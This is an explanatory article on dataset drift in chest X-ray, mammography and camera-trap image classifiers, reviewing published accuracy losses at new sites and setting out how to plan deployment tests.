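# Dataset Drift in Medical and Environmental Image Classifiers, and How to Test for It Before Deployment

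## What dataset drift is and how it makes image classifiers fail

Dataset drift is any difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. Many papers call it distribution shift or dataset shift. It can arise between sites, when a hospital adopts a classifier trained on another hospital's scans, or over time, when a hospital replaces its scanner. Image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, are sensitive to drift, and their users in medicine and environmental monitoring often lack the labels they would need to detect the loss of accuracy.

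### Training and held-out testing

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers gather labelled images, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. CheXNet, a well-known medical example, takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability of pneumonia. Its developers used a public set of 112,120 X-rays, and *CheXNet* (2017) reported that the network outperformed the average radiologist.

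A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on others, so developers hold back some labelled images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the usual division into a training set that fixes the parameters, a tuning set that guides choices such as when to stop, and a test set used only for evaluation. Normally all three come from one pool of images, so the test score estimates performance on further images from that pool. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat the score as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution, which does not cover data from any other distribution.

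Developers still publish such scores as headline figures. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) released a detector for UK mammals and birds with a mean average precision of 0.984. This measure summarises how well a detector finds and names objects, and its maximum is 1. The paper states that the test images came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images, and it leaves performance at new sites to future work.

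For a task with two classes, disease and no disease, the classifier returns a score, and its users choose a threshold above which they treat the image as positive. That threshold is the operating point, and it fixes two error rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive images that the classifier marks positive: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of truly negative images that it marks negative: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).

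Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), and the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on how the images are ranked, it can stay the same at a new site even when every score shifts up or down and the old threshold no longer gives the same sensitivity.

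### How the distribution can change

Write X for the image and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of image and label occurs, and drift means that P(X, Y) in training differs from P(X, Y) in use. The joint distribution factorises in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, count a change in any of these factors as drift.

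Acquisition shift comes from changes in how images are made. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) defines it as a change in P(X | Z), where X is the image and Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The same anatomy then produces a different image. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive held the emergency images with black and white inverted. Camera traps (cameras triggered by heat or movement) differ similarly, since some light night scenes with infrared and others with a white flash. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) names changes in camera type or settings as a common cause of drift in images.

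Statisticians often classify acquisition shift as a form of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the distribution of labels for a given image, P(Y | X), does not. A network can still fail under this shift because it learns its rule from a finite sample. As Dombrowski and colleagues point out, a simple rule can work well where training images were plentiful and badly where they were rare.

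Prevalence shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. A disease outbreak causes it, and so does moving a camera trap. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that the mix of species differed between camera locations, and noted that it also changes with the seasons. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) is proportional to P(X | Y) P(Y), so the correct probability of a class given the same image rises and falls with the prevalence of that class.

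In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, meaning that the correct label for the same image changes. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of patchy ground-glass opacity on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In environmental surveys, the equivalent is a change of classification scheme. DeepFaune, a European camera-trap classifier, puts all birds in one class, while the UK model separates wood pigeons from buzzards. If a survey switches from DeepFaune's classes to the UK model's, the correct label for the same bird photograph changes.

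When a classifier moves to a new site, several of these changes usually occur together, along with others such as older patients or different vegetation. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand, where the devices, demographics, disease prevalence and season all differed. Identifying which changes are present helps in choosing a correction, because some corrections that work against acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

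### Shortcuts

Drift would do less harm if classifiers relied on the same features as doctors and zoologists. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because any feature that predicts the label can lower the loss, whatever its connection with the disease or the animal. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it is called a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that depended heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. Chest tubes can be shortcuts too. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many X-rays with that label, and a tube is easier to detect than the collapse.

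Held-out testing does not expose the shortcut, because the test images contain the same ink and tubes, so the shortcut raises the score. The classifier fails when it is used where the ink or tubes no longer accompany the disease. For example, patients with collapsed lungs arrive at an emergency department before anyone has inserted a tube, and a classifier that relies on tubes will label them healthy.

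The classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class, gives little protection against drift. In the usual design, the probabilities across the classifier's classes must sum to one even when an image is unfamiliar, and no step in the calculation measures how closely the image resembles the training data. In one sequence from Beery and colleagues' camera traps, the classifier labeled a bobcat a domestic cat in all three frames, with a mean confidence of 0.82. It labeled another bobcat, in an unfamiliar pose, a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

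One way to confirm that a classifier uses a shortcut is to train another version to ignore it. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for view position, the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest. Their pneumonia classifier did better than a standard one on X-rays from an outside hospital, which suggests that the standard one had relied on view position.

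### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues' study is still one of the clearest demonstrations of a classifier relying on a shortcut. They rebuilt the CheXNet model and collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained one model on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, kept each patient's images in a single split, and reserved the Indiana images for external testing of the pneumonia models. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

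| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The internal score was significantly higher than the external one in three of five comparisons. The model trained on pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images taken separately, hardly different from the models trained on a single source. The gain came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of NIH ones, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

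A network can apply that rule only if it can identify the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right, but it could also identify the source from most other regions of the image.

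The team then tested the explanation on five cohorts of 20,000 patients. Each cohort drew half its patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had equal rates, the model's AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 on Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, which made the shortcut stronger, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

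The natural comparisons are harder to interpret than the engineered ones. Mount Sinai labeled cases more liberally, counting one as positive even if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, and most of its patients were inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The gap between hospitals therefore reflects acquisition, prevalence and concept shift as well as a change of population. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so every figure in the last column has a wide margin of error. The pooled model had the highest AUC at Indiana, so pooling may well have helped, but 0.931 was not a fair forecast of its AUC there.

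The measured effect of drift also depends on the metric. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set to obtain 95% sensitivity, as a screening programme might want. At that sensitivity, the Mount Sinai model's specificity was 43.2% at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9.0% in Indiana, although its AUC did not differ significantly between Mount Sinai and Indiana. The 9.0% figure is rough because Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so the threshold there depends on one or two X-rays. Resetting the threshold also requires labels from the new site, and a hospital that installs the model at its old threshold would not have used them.

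### Animals at unseen camera locations

The camera-trap study avoids several of these complications. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes of animal plus empty frames. All the cameras were in one region, so the species stayed the same and mainly the setting changed. The team trained on images taken at ten locations on even-numbered days and tested performance at familiar locations on images from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and species. They tested performance at unfamiliar locations on images from nine other locations.

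On full images, excluding empty frames, top-1 error (the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong) rose from 19.06% at familiar locations to 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so prevalence shift probably does not explain the rise. The background is a more likely cause. It hardly changes between pictures from a fixed camera, so a classifier can learn to use it to predict which animals are present.

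Differences in background do not fully explain the higher error at new locations. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced error to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The crops still reflected each location's lighting, camera rendering, and typical animal distance and pose. Using all the training images from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on crops from new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than classifying them, with mean average precision falling only from about 77% to about 71%.

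These networks date from 2018 and current ones are stronger, but the test design is still in use. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same dataset to test recognition across continents. The original test is also mild compared with moving to another region, where a camera can photograph species that the classifier has no class for. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy in a new region sometimes falls off "catastrophically" because of these new species and the change in background.

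### Underspecification

In the pooled pneumonia data, any model that maximised its internal score had to use the hospital as a shortcut, so one would expect two models with the same training to share the fault. D'Amour and colleagues identified a separate problem, which appears even when maximising that score doesn't require a shortcut. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with nearly the same expected loss on the training distribution, much as a system with fewer equations than unknowns has many solutions. These classifiers can rely on different features, and arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developer gets.

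To show this, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Their mean accuracy on ordinary held-out images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict accuracy on the pixelated ones, as the correlations were weak and their confidence intervals included zero.

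The same thing happened with a model for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that was intended for clinical use. Ten versions differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on a type of retinal camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007, though from only 287 images). Two versions produced probabilities that matched observed disease almost equally well on each familiar camera type, but they differed in how well they matched it on the new one. The evidence was weaker for a skin-condition model. Its accuracy varied between versions within some skin types, but chance could account for most of that variation, and the paper calls the result exploratory.

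The held-out score is a partial guide to robustness. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with more training data tend to improve on shifted images roughly in step with their ordinary accuracy, so a big difference in score between two designs helps predict which will be more robust. The score doesn't help when candidates are tied or nearly tied. A developer who trains ten versions and ships the one that leads by a tenth of a point has in effect picked at random as far as accuracy on the new camera is concerned. Only images that resemble those from the new camera could have informed the choice.

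### Failure without warning

A drifting classifier keeps returning answers in the usual format, so its failures are harder to notice than a crash and can do more harm. Checking those answers against the truth is often infeasible, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, because the labels do not exist, and supplying them is commonly the reason for buying the classifier. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, add that a gradual decline can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. The published score continues to influence users' beliefs about the classifier, and Zech and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust a system more than its performance at their own hospital warrants.

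These errors are most dangerous when the classifier's output determines what happens next. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier relies on ink markings and gives an unmarked melanoma a low score. If the clinic sends the patient home because of that score, nobody takes the biopsy that would have exposed the error. False alarms tend to be corrected because a positive result usually leads to a further test, although the patient then undergoes an unnecessary procedure.

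Drift can also distort wildlife counts. The Environment Act 2021 requires the UK government to halt the decline of species abundance in England by 2030. Fergus and colleagues propose using camera traps to fill the gaps in the official figures for mammals and to track non-native animals such as muntjac and grey squirrel. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of images, but mistakes from drift don't because every image from the affected cameras shares the cause. If a survey replaces half its cameras and the classifier then misses more foxes at night, the count drops, and an analyst who sees only the totals will report a decline in foxes.

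## How much accuracy has been lost in hospitals and in the field

Most image classifiers do somewhat worse at a new hospital or camera site, but the loss varies greatly. Radiology algorithms typically lose a few hundredths of AUC, although a sizeable minority lose far more and a few improve. Wildlife classifiers lose anywhere from almost none to most of their accuracy. Researchers obtained nearly all these figures by running classifiers on stored images, so the figures measure errors but seldom their effects on patients or conservation decisions.

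### Radiology algorithms on outside data

The most cited count is in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022). It covers 83 peer-reviewed studies, published from January 2015 to April 2021, of 86 deep-learning algorithms that made a diagnosis from images alone and were tested on both internal and external data. Seventy algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data, 42 of them by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 by at least 0.10. If an algorithm's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, it wrongly ranks one in five pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, up from one in ten.

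Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full spread.

| Change in AUC on external data | Share of the 86 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1.1% |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Change of less than 0.05 either way | 46.5% |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 24.4% |

Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why 70 of the 86 algorithms did worse. But 28 of the 70 lost less than 0.05, which chance could easily produce in a small test set, and the external sets were significantly smaller than the development sets. Drift is the obvious explanation for most of the losses, though probably not the only one, because an internal score also tends to be too high when developers have checked it repeatedly while building the model.

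The gains deserve some suspicion. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes the review as saying that external scores may be misleadingly high because the outside dataset holds only easy cases or because its images contain shortcuts such as markers or text. The study with the largest gain used public breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples as its external data.

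Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss. Neither the number of images in the development dataset nor the number of institutions that supplied them had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against the common advice to train on data from more hospitals. The algorithms dealt with different diseases and parts of the body, and the studies used different performance measures, so Yu and colleagues could not pool the results, and the variation might have hidden a real effect. If publication bias has kept poor external results out of the literature, the true losses are larger than the review suggests. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively, and the review compares scores, not patient outcomes.

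An earlier review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covered 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% at external validation, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

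Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed later work in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*. They looked for studies of CT and MRI classifiers from January 2022 to June 2025 that gave both internal and external results. Only six qualified, and at the first screening they rejected 211 records for lack of external validation. The table gives the internal figure first and the external one second.

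| Task | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | 0.91 → 0.90 | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 0.95 → 0.91 | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, brain MRI | 0.95 → 0.933 | – | – |
| Nasopharynx, MRI | 0.92 → 0.88 | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Neck fractures, CT | – | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

The sixth study, on bone metastases, reported accuracy rather than AUC, with a fall from 92.3% to 91.1%. The median loss of AUC was about 0.03. That is smaller than many of the losses Yu and colleagues found, but six studies are too few to show that the technology has improved. The review also contains slips, such as listing prostate cancer as the target of the nasopharynx study.

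Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity suffers most. Their own table gives this little support, because specificity rose in two of the four studies that reported it and fell by only one percentage point in another. The conclusion rests on the fracture detector, whose false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every 100 patients without a fracture when it was tested on an older group of trauma patients. Only 50 patients in its test set had no fracture, so each one moves the figure by two percentage points, but a 24-point fall in specificity is still unlikely to be due to chance. None of the six studies used its algorithm in live care, so nobody observed whether the extra alarms delayed or misdirected treatment.

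The multiple sclerosis result shows how much training choices can matter. The external AUC was 0.933 with synthetic lesions added to the training images and 0.836 without them.

Some reviews find no loss of accuracy, but they make a weaker comparison. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning for Detecting Referable Age-Related Macular Degeneration* compared nine studies that had external validation with five that did not. Pooled sensitivity was 0.91 with external validation and 0.90 without it, and pooled specificity was 0.94 with it and 0.91 without it. Neither difference was significant. Because the two groups tested different algorithms on different patients, an algorithm could do badly on outside data and still be in the higher-scoring group. The comparison therefore can't rule out the losses that Yu and colleagues measured within single studies.

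### New scanners and new software

The reviews rely heavily on AUC, which ignores the operating point. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) showed what AUC can miss in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 to find breast cancer on mammograms from 12,285 British cases. They set the threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on further scans from a Hologic machine, then applied it unchanged to scans from three other manufacturers' machines.

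The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. The paper summarises the two rates with Youden's index,

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On scans from an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, J was 0.295. An index that low could mean, for example, a sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of about 35%, or the reverse. Roschewitz and colleagues then realigned the model's scores with those from the Hologic machine, and J rose to 0.651. Realignment leaves the order of the images unchanged. The model could therefore still tell cancers from healthy tissue, and the misplaced threshold had cost it more than half of its index.

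Realignment barely changed J for the Siemens machines (0.599 before, 0.594 after) or the GE machines (0.644 before, 0.640 after), because changes in sensitivity and specificity offset each other. A clinic would still notice more missed cancers or more healthy women called back for tests. Similarly, a tissue-slide classifier's AUC generalised across two hospitals with different staining, but its balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted.

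These scans came from real machines, although the Hungarian and British sites may also differ in their patients. The team only simulated change over time. They mixed stored images from two scanners in proportions that shifted each week, to imitate a clinic replacing its equipment. They also sharpened the Hologic images to imitate a software update, which changed the balance suddenly and substantially. A real update could alter images in other ways. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that such drift could cause missed or unnecessary diagnoses with severe consequences. The warning is reasonable, but it is an inference, since no patient in the study received a result from the model.

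*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from a real software update. Its models estimate whether a breast lump is malignant from patient details such as age and from wave speeds measured by shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that uses the speed of a wave through tissue to measure stiffness. The models don't take the image itself as input, so the study is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. The comparison is unusually well controlled, however, because a physician measured the same 385 patients with both the old and the new software.

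The new software could display a wider range of speeds, and the mean of the first reading rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. Three models had been trained only on readings from the old software. After the update, the AUC of a logistic regression rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and that of a model built from decision trees rose from 0.872 to 0.934, but that of a third model, called MARS, fell from 0.894 to 0.847 (p = 0.045). The update seems to have made the readings more informative, and two of the models could use the extra information without retraining. Nobody could have predicted from the size of the change in the readings which models would improve. This study was also retrospective and had no record of patient outcomes.

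*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* classes a new scanner model as a major change that needs comprehensive re-validation, and recommends a more limited check when a laboratory replaces a scanner with another of the same model.

### Working clinics

Studies of classifiers in working clinics are much rarer. The best-known one concerns Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Cai and colleagues write that the system had an AUC of 0.99 on two retrospective datasets but performed less well in 11 rural clinics in Thailand, though they do not say by how much. They suggest, without evidence, that the clinics may have had less advanced imaging software. The field study itself, by Beede and colleagues in 2020, found problems with image quality and clinic conditions. Such problems affect patients more directly than a lower score on stored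 images does, but they do not show that anyone's eyesight suffered.

*The silent trial* reports that a Canadian model for kidney ultrasound also did much worse on live data. The new patients were younger, and the images looked different even after the same preprocessing. The model's developers had kept its output out of clinical decisions, so the failure did not affect care.

### Camera traps in new regions

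Animal classifiers show the same wide spread. Fergus and colleagues describe a test by Tabak and colleagues in which a model trained on camera-trap images from the United States scored 81.8% on Canadian images. Both sets showed the same species, so species missing from the training data cannot explain the result. Reported accuracies for camera-trap models are commonly in the high 90s on images from their own sites. That would put the loss at around 15 percentage points, though this estimate uses typical accuracies in the field rather than this model's own baseline.

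Other models have performed better at new sites. In Gabon, Whytock and colleagues tested a classifier on 23,868 images from 227 camera stations that had supplied no training data. It classified 90% of the images correctly, even though some showed species missing from its training set. But overall accuracy depends mostly on the most common animals, so a classifier can score 90% and still do poorly on rare ones.

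Outside researchers have also tested an earlier British model, the Conservation AI UK Mammals classifier. Its precision was above 0.80 for foxes and hedgehogs, but it missed too many animals until its users retrained it. Another study, at a safari park, found accuracy above 0.90 for four species and a strong correlation with human counts. The comparison with human counts matters most for a survey, whose purpose is to count animals. Few camera-trap studies include one, so there is little evidence on how much classification errors distort population figures.

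### Foundation models at unfamiliar sites

Tabak's and Whytock's models learned mainly from camera-trap images. Foundation models learn first from much broader collections, which might include enough variety for the models to work at a new site. CLIP, a widely used foundation model, learned to match images with captions. It can classify an animal without further training by choosing the class name that best fits the image, a method called zero-shot classification.

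*WildIng* tested CLIP and related models across continents. The team added a small trainable component, called an adapter, to CLIP and trained it on images from Snapshot Serengeti, a large African camera-trap project. The adapted model's accuracy was 84.77% on other African images but only 16.17% on the unfamiliar camera locations in Beery and colleagues' American dataset.

Drift in appearance accounts for only part of this drop in accuracy. The African data had 46 classes and the American data had 16, with different animals, so the model also had to identify species that were absent from its adaptation data. The comparison with unadapted models is more informative because it uses the same American images.

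| Model | No wildlife adaptation | Adapter trained on African images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.67% | 16.17% |
| Long-CLIP | 37.55% | 18.73% |
| BioCLIP | 14.53% | 8.59% |

Training on African wildlife roughly halved the accuracy of CLIP and Long-CLIP on images from America. BioCLIP had been pre-trained on millions of biological images, but it was the least accurate of the three with or without the adapter, so that pre-training gave no protection here. WildIng's method, which adds a written description of each image, reached 39.96% accuracy.

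Accuracy falls less when the new camera locations are in the same region as the training locations. WildCLIP, a CLIP-based model trained on American images, scored 91.70% at familiar camera locations and 84.47% at new ones. That loss of about 7 points is smaller than the roughly 11 points lost by Beery and colleagues' 2018 network on cropped images. The comparison is rough because the two teams selected their images differently, but it suggests that the gap between familiar and new locations has narrowed.

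*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of a wildlife foundation model. Its benchmark, StreamTrap, combines images from 17 public datasets and covers 546 fixed cameras, each with more than 1,000 images taken over at least six months. The team cropped each image to the area around the animal and tested BioCLIP 2, a successor to BioCLIP that can name more than 800,000 species. They averaged accuracy across species, so that rare animals counted as much as common ones.

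Without any training at the site, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. These differences don't measure accuracy lost to drift, because the model has no score from its original setting to compare with. Blurred images and similar-looking species can also lower the score at a camera. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will work at a survey team's own camera. The model's confidence helped only moderately, since many cameras had confident predictions but poor accuracy, or the reverse.

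The scores also depended on Jeon and colleagues telling the model which species to expect at each camera, as an ecologist who knows the area often could. When they withheld this information at ten randomly chosen cameras, the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, and its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%.

These results concern wildlife, and a foundation model for tissue slides or X-rays may do better or worse. But they show that broad pre-training alone does not guarantee that a classifier is safe to use in a new setting.

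### Retraining at a fixed camera

The obvious fix for a poor score is to label some images from the site and continue training. StreamTrap tests this in chronological order, as a survey would do it. It divides each camera's images into periods of about 30 days, merging those with fewer than 200 images, then trains the model on everything up to the end of one period and tests it on the next.

Ordinary retraining lowered the model's accuracy at all 20 cameras, which were chosen to span good and bad starting accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% without site training to 53.2%, and in the worst case, it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

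One reason is that a camera photographs whatever happens to walk past. On average, the two commonest species supplied about 71% of a camera's images, some 4,500 pictures, while the two rarest supplied about 49. A model trained on such a collection learns to favour the common animals. The mix also changes from one period to the next, which is prevalence shift at a single site. Jeon and colleagues measure it as

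TCDS = (1 / (n − 1)) Σⱼ Σ꜀ |pⱼ(c) − pⱼ₊₁(c)|,

where n is the number of periods and pⱼ(c) is the share of images in period j that show species c. The value is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if consecutive periods never have a species in common. Two cameras in the paper had values of 0.12 and 0.77.

To separate the two causes, the team also trained a model for each camera on labelled images from all periods at once, including later ones. This removes most of the change over time, but the retrained model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. Much of the loss therefore came from ordinary retraining on scarce, lopsided data rather than from drift.

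A more careful method raised average accuracy at the 20 cameras to 82.2%. It combined a loss function that corrects for unequal numbers of images per species with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The paper describes the improvement over the untrained model as consistent, but in its results accuracy fell at five of the 20 cameras, by 6.7 points at one of them. When trained on images from every period, the same method averaged 90.4%. The difference of about 8 points is a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by training without images from later periods, though the second model also had more images to learn from.

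Retraining also took time to improve accuracy. For eight cameras with more than a year of images, the team stopped updating the model at different stages and tested it on the periods that followed. Accuracy was 76.2% with no updates, 73.1% when updates stopped after the first quarter of the periods, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. These figures are not strictly comparable because each covers different later images, but a survey that retrained its model only once, early on, could easily have had lower accuracy than if it had not retrained at all. Simple rules for deciding when to retrain, such as doing so when the model's confidence drops, did little better than guessing.

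The main results exclude any species with fewer than ten images in a period. When Jeon and colleagues added these species to the test at ten cameras, the original model scored 73.1%, while the model trained carefully on images from all periods fell from 88.3% to 66.8%. Ecologists are often most interested in these species because some are threatened. The study did not measure how the errors would affect population estimates or decisions about protection.

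## Setting the deployment conditions and the pass mark

Losses vary so much between sites that a hospital or a nature reserve cannot predict its own from published averages. It has to test the classifier on its own images, and before it starts it should write down which conditions the classifier must cope with and what result counts as a pass. Testers who decide these things after seeing the results can choose the conditions and pass mark that favour the classifier.

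In one hypothetical case, a hospital wants a classifier that flags chest X-rays showing pneumonia. The developers trained it at another hospital, which treats mainly inpatients and uses a different manufacturer's scanner. Pneumonia appears in 10% of X-rays there but in about 1% at the new hospital, where most patients are outpatients. In a second hypothetical case, an English nature reserve wants a camera-trap classifier to track muntjac, a small non-native deer. Muntjac appear in 10% of images at the reserve that supplied the training data, and the new reserve expects about 1%. Each classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 on held-out images from its original site.

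### Listing what may change

The list should cover how the images are made, what appears in them and how people label them. The team marks each change as expected, possible or excluded from use.

| Change | Chest X-ray classifier | Camera-trap classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Expected: detector from another manufacturer | Expected: newer camera model |
| Optics and lighting | Possible: different X-ray beam energy | Possible: white flash instead of infrared |
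| Processing | Expected: different contrast and sharpening. Possible: later software updates | Possible: stronger file compression |
| Protocol | Expected: fewer bedside X-rays. Excluded: side views | Expected: cameras mounted lower. Excluded: baited cameras |
| Population and setting | Expected: healthier patients. Excluded: children | Expected: denser woodland |
| Prevalence | Expected: fall from 10% to 1% | Expected: fall from 10% to 1% |
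| Unseen classes | Possible: a new lung infection | Expected: Chinese water deer, which resemble muntjac |
| Season | Expected: more pneumonia in winter | Expected: summer foliage. Possible: snow |
| Labelling | Possible: radiologists count doubtful cases as positive | Possible: volunteers stop labelling half-hidden animals |

An expected change is one that is already present at the new site or certain to occur there, so the classifier must pass a test that includes it. A possible change is one that could occur during the planned period of use. If the team can obtain or simulate suitable images, it tests the classifier on them. Otherwise, it records the change as untested so that staff know to run a new check if the change occurs.

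Radiographers and wardens will know about many of these changes before any data scientist does. Asking them about specific image features helps, because "new scanner" covers several changes at once. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical image models, lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the features that can vary with the scanner or imaging protocol.

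An exclusion only works if someone enforces it. The X-ray software could read the patient's age from the image file and withhold scores for children, while the reserve would have to record which cameras have bait.

Automatically excluding images can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app may score better because many of the photographs it rejects are clear pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends checking what share of images the filter rejects and recalculating the results with every rejected image counted as an error. If a filter rejects 10 of 100 positive images and the classifier finds 81 of the other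 90, the classifier's sensitivity is 90% on the accepted images and 81% in this worst case.

### Drawing the causal links

A list does not show which changes occur together or which ones a correction could deal with. Castro, Walker and Glocker recommend a causal diagram for this purpose in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They begin by gathering background facts about how people collected and labelled the images. They then establish whether the image causes the label or the reverse, look for differences between the datasets, including differences in acquisition, and ask how the images were selected. The last step is to draw all of this as a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. For the X-ray classifier, the core of it is:

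pneumonia → state of the lungs → image ← scanner, processing and protocol

The choice of hospital determines the scanner and which patients arrive. The mix of patients determines how common pneumonia is and what other illnesses the images show. To isolate the scanner's effect on accuracy, the team would need images of similar patients from both scanners.

The direction of the causal arrow between image and label is less obvious. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing an X-ray could change a radiologist's reading but not a laboratory result, so a label based on a laboratory test does not depend on the image. Labels taken from radiology reports are ambiguous, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

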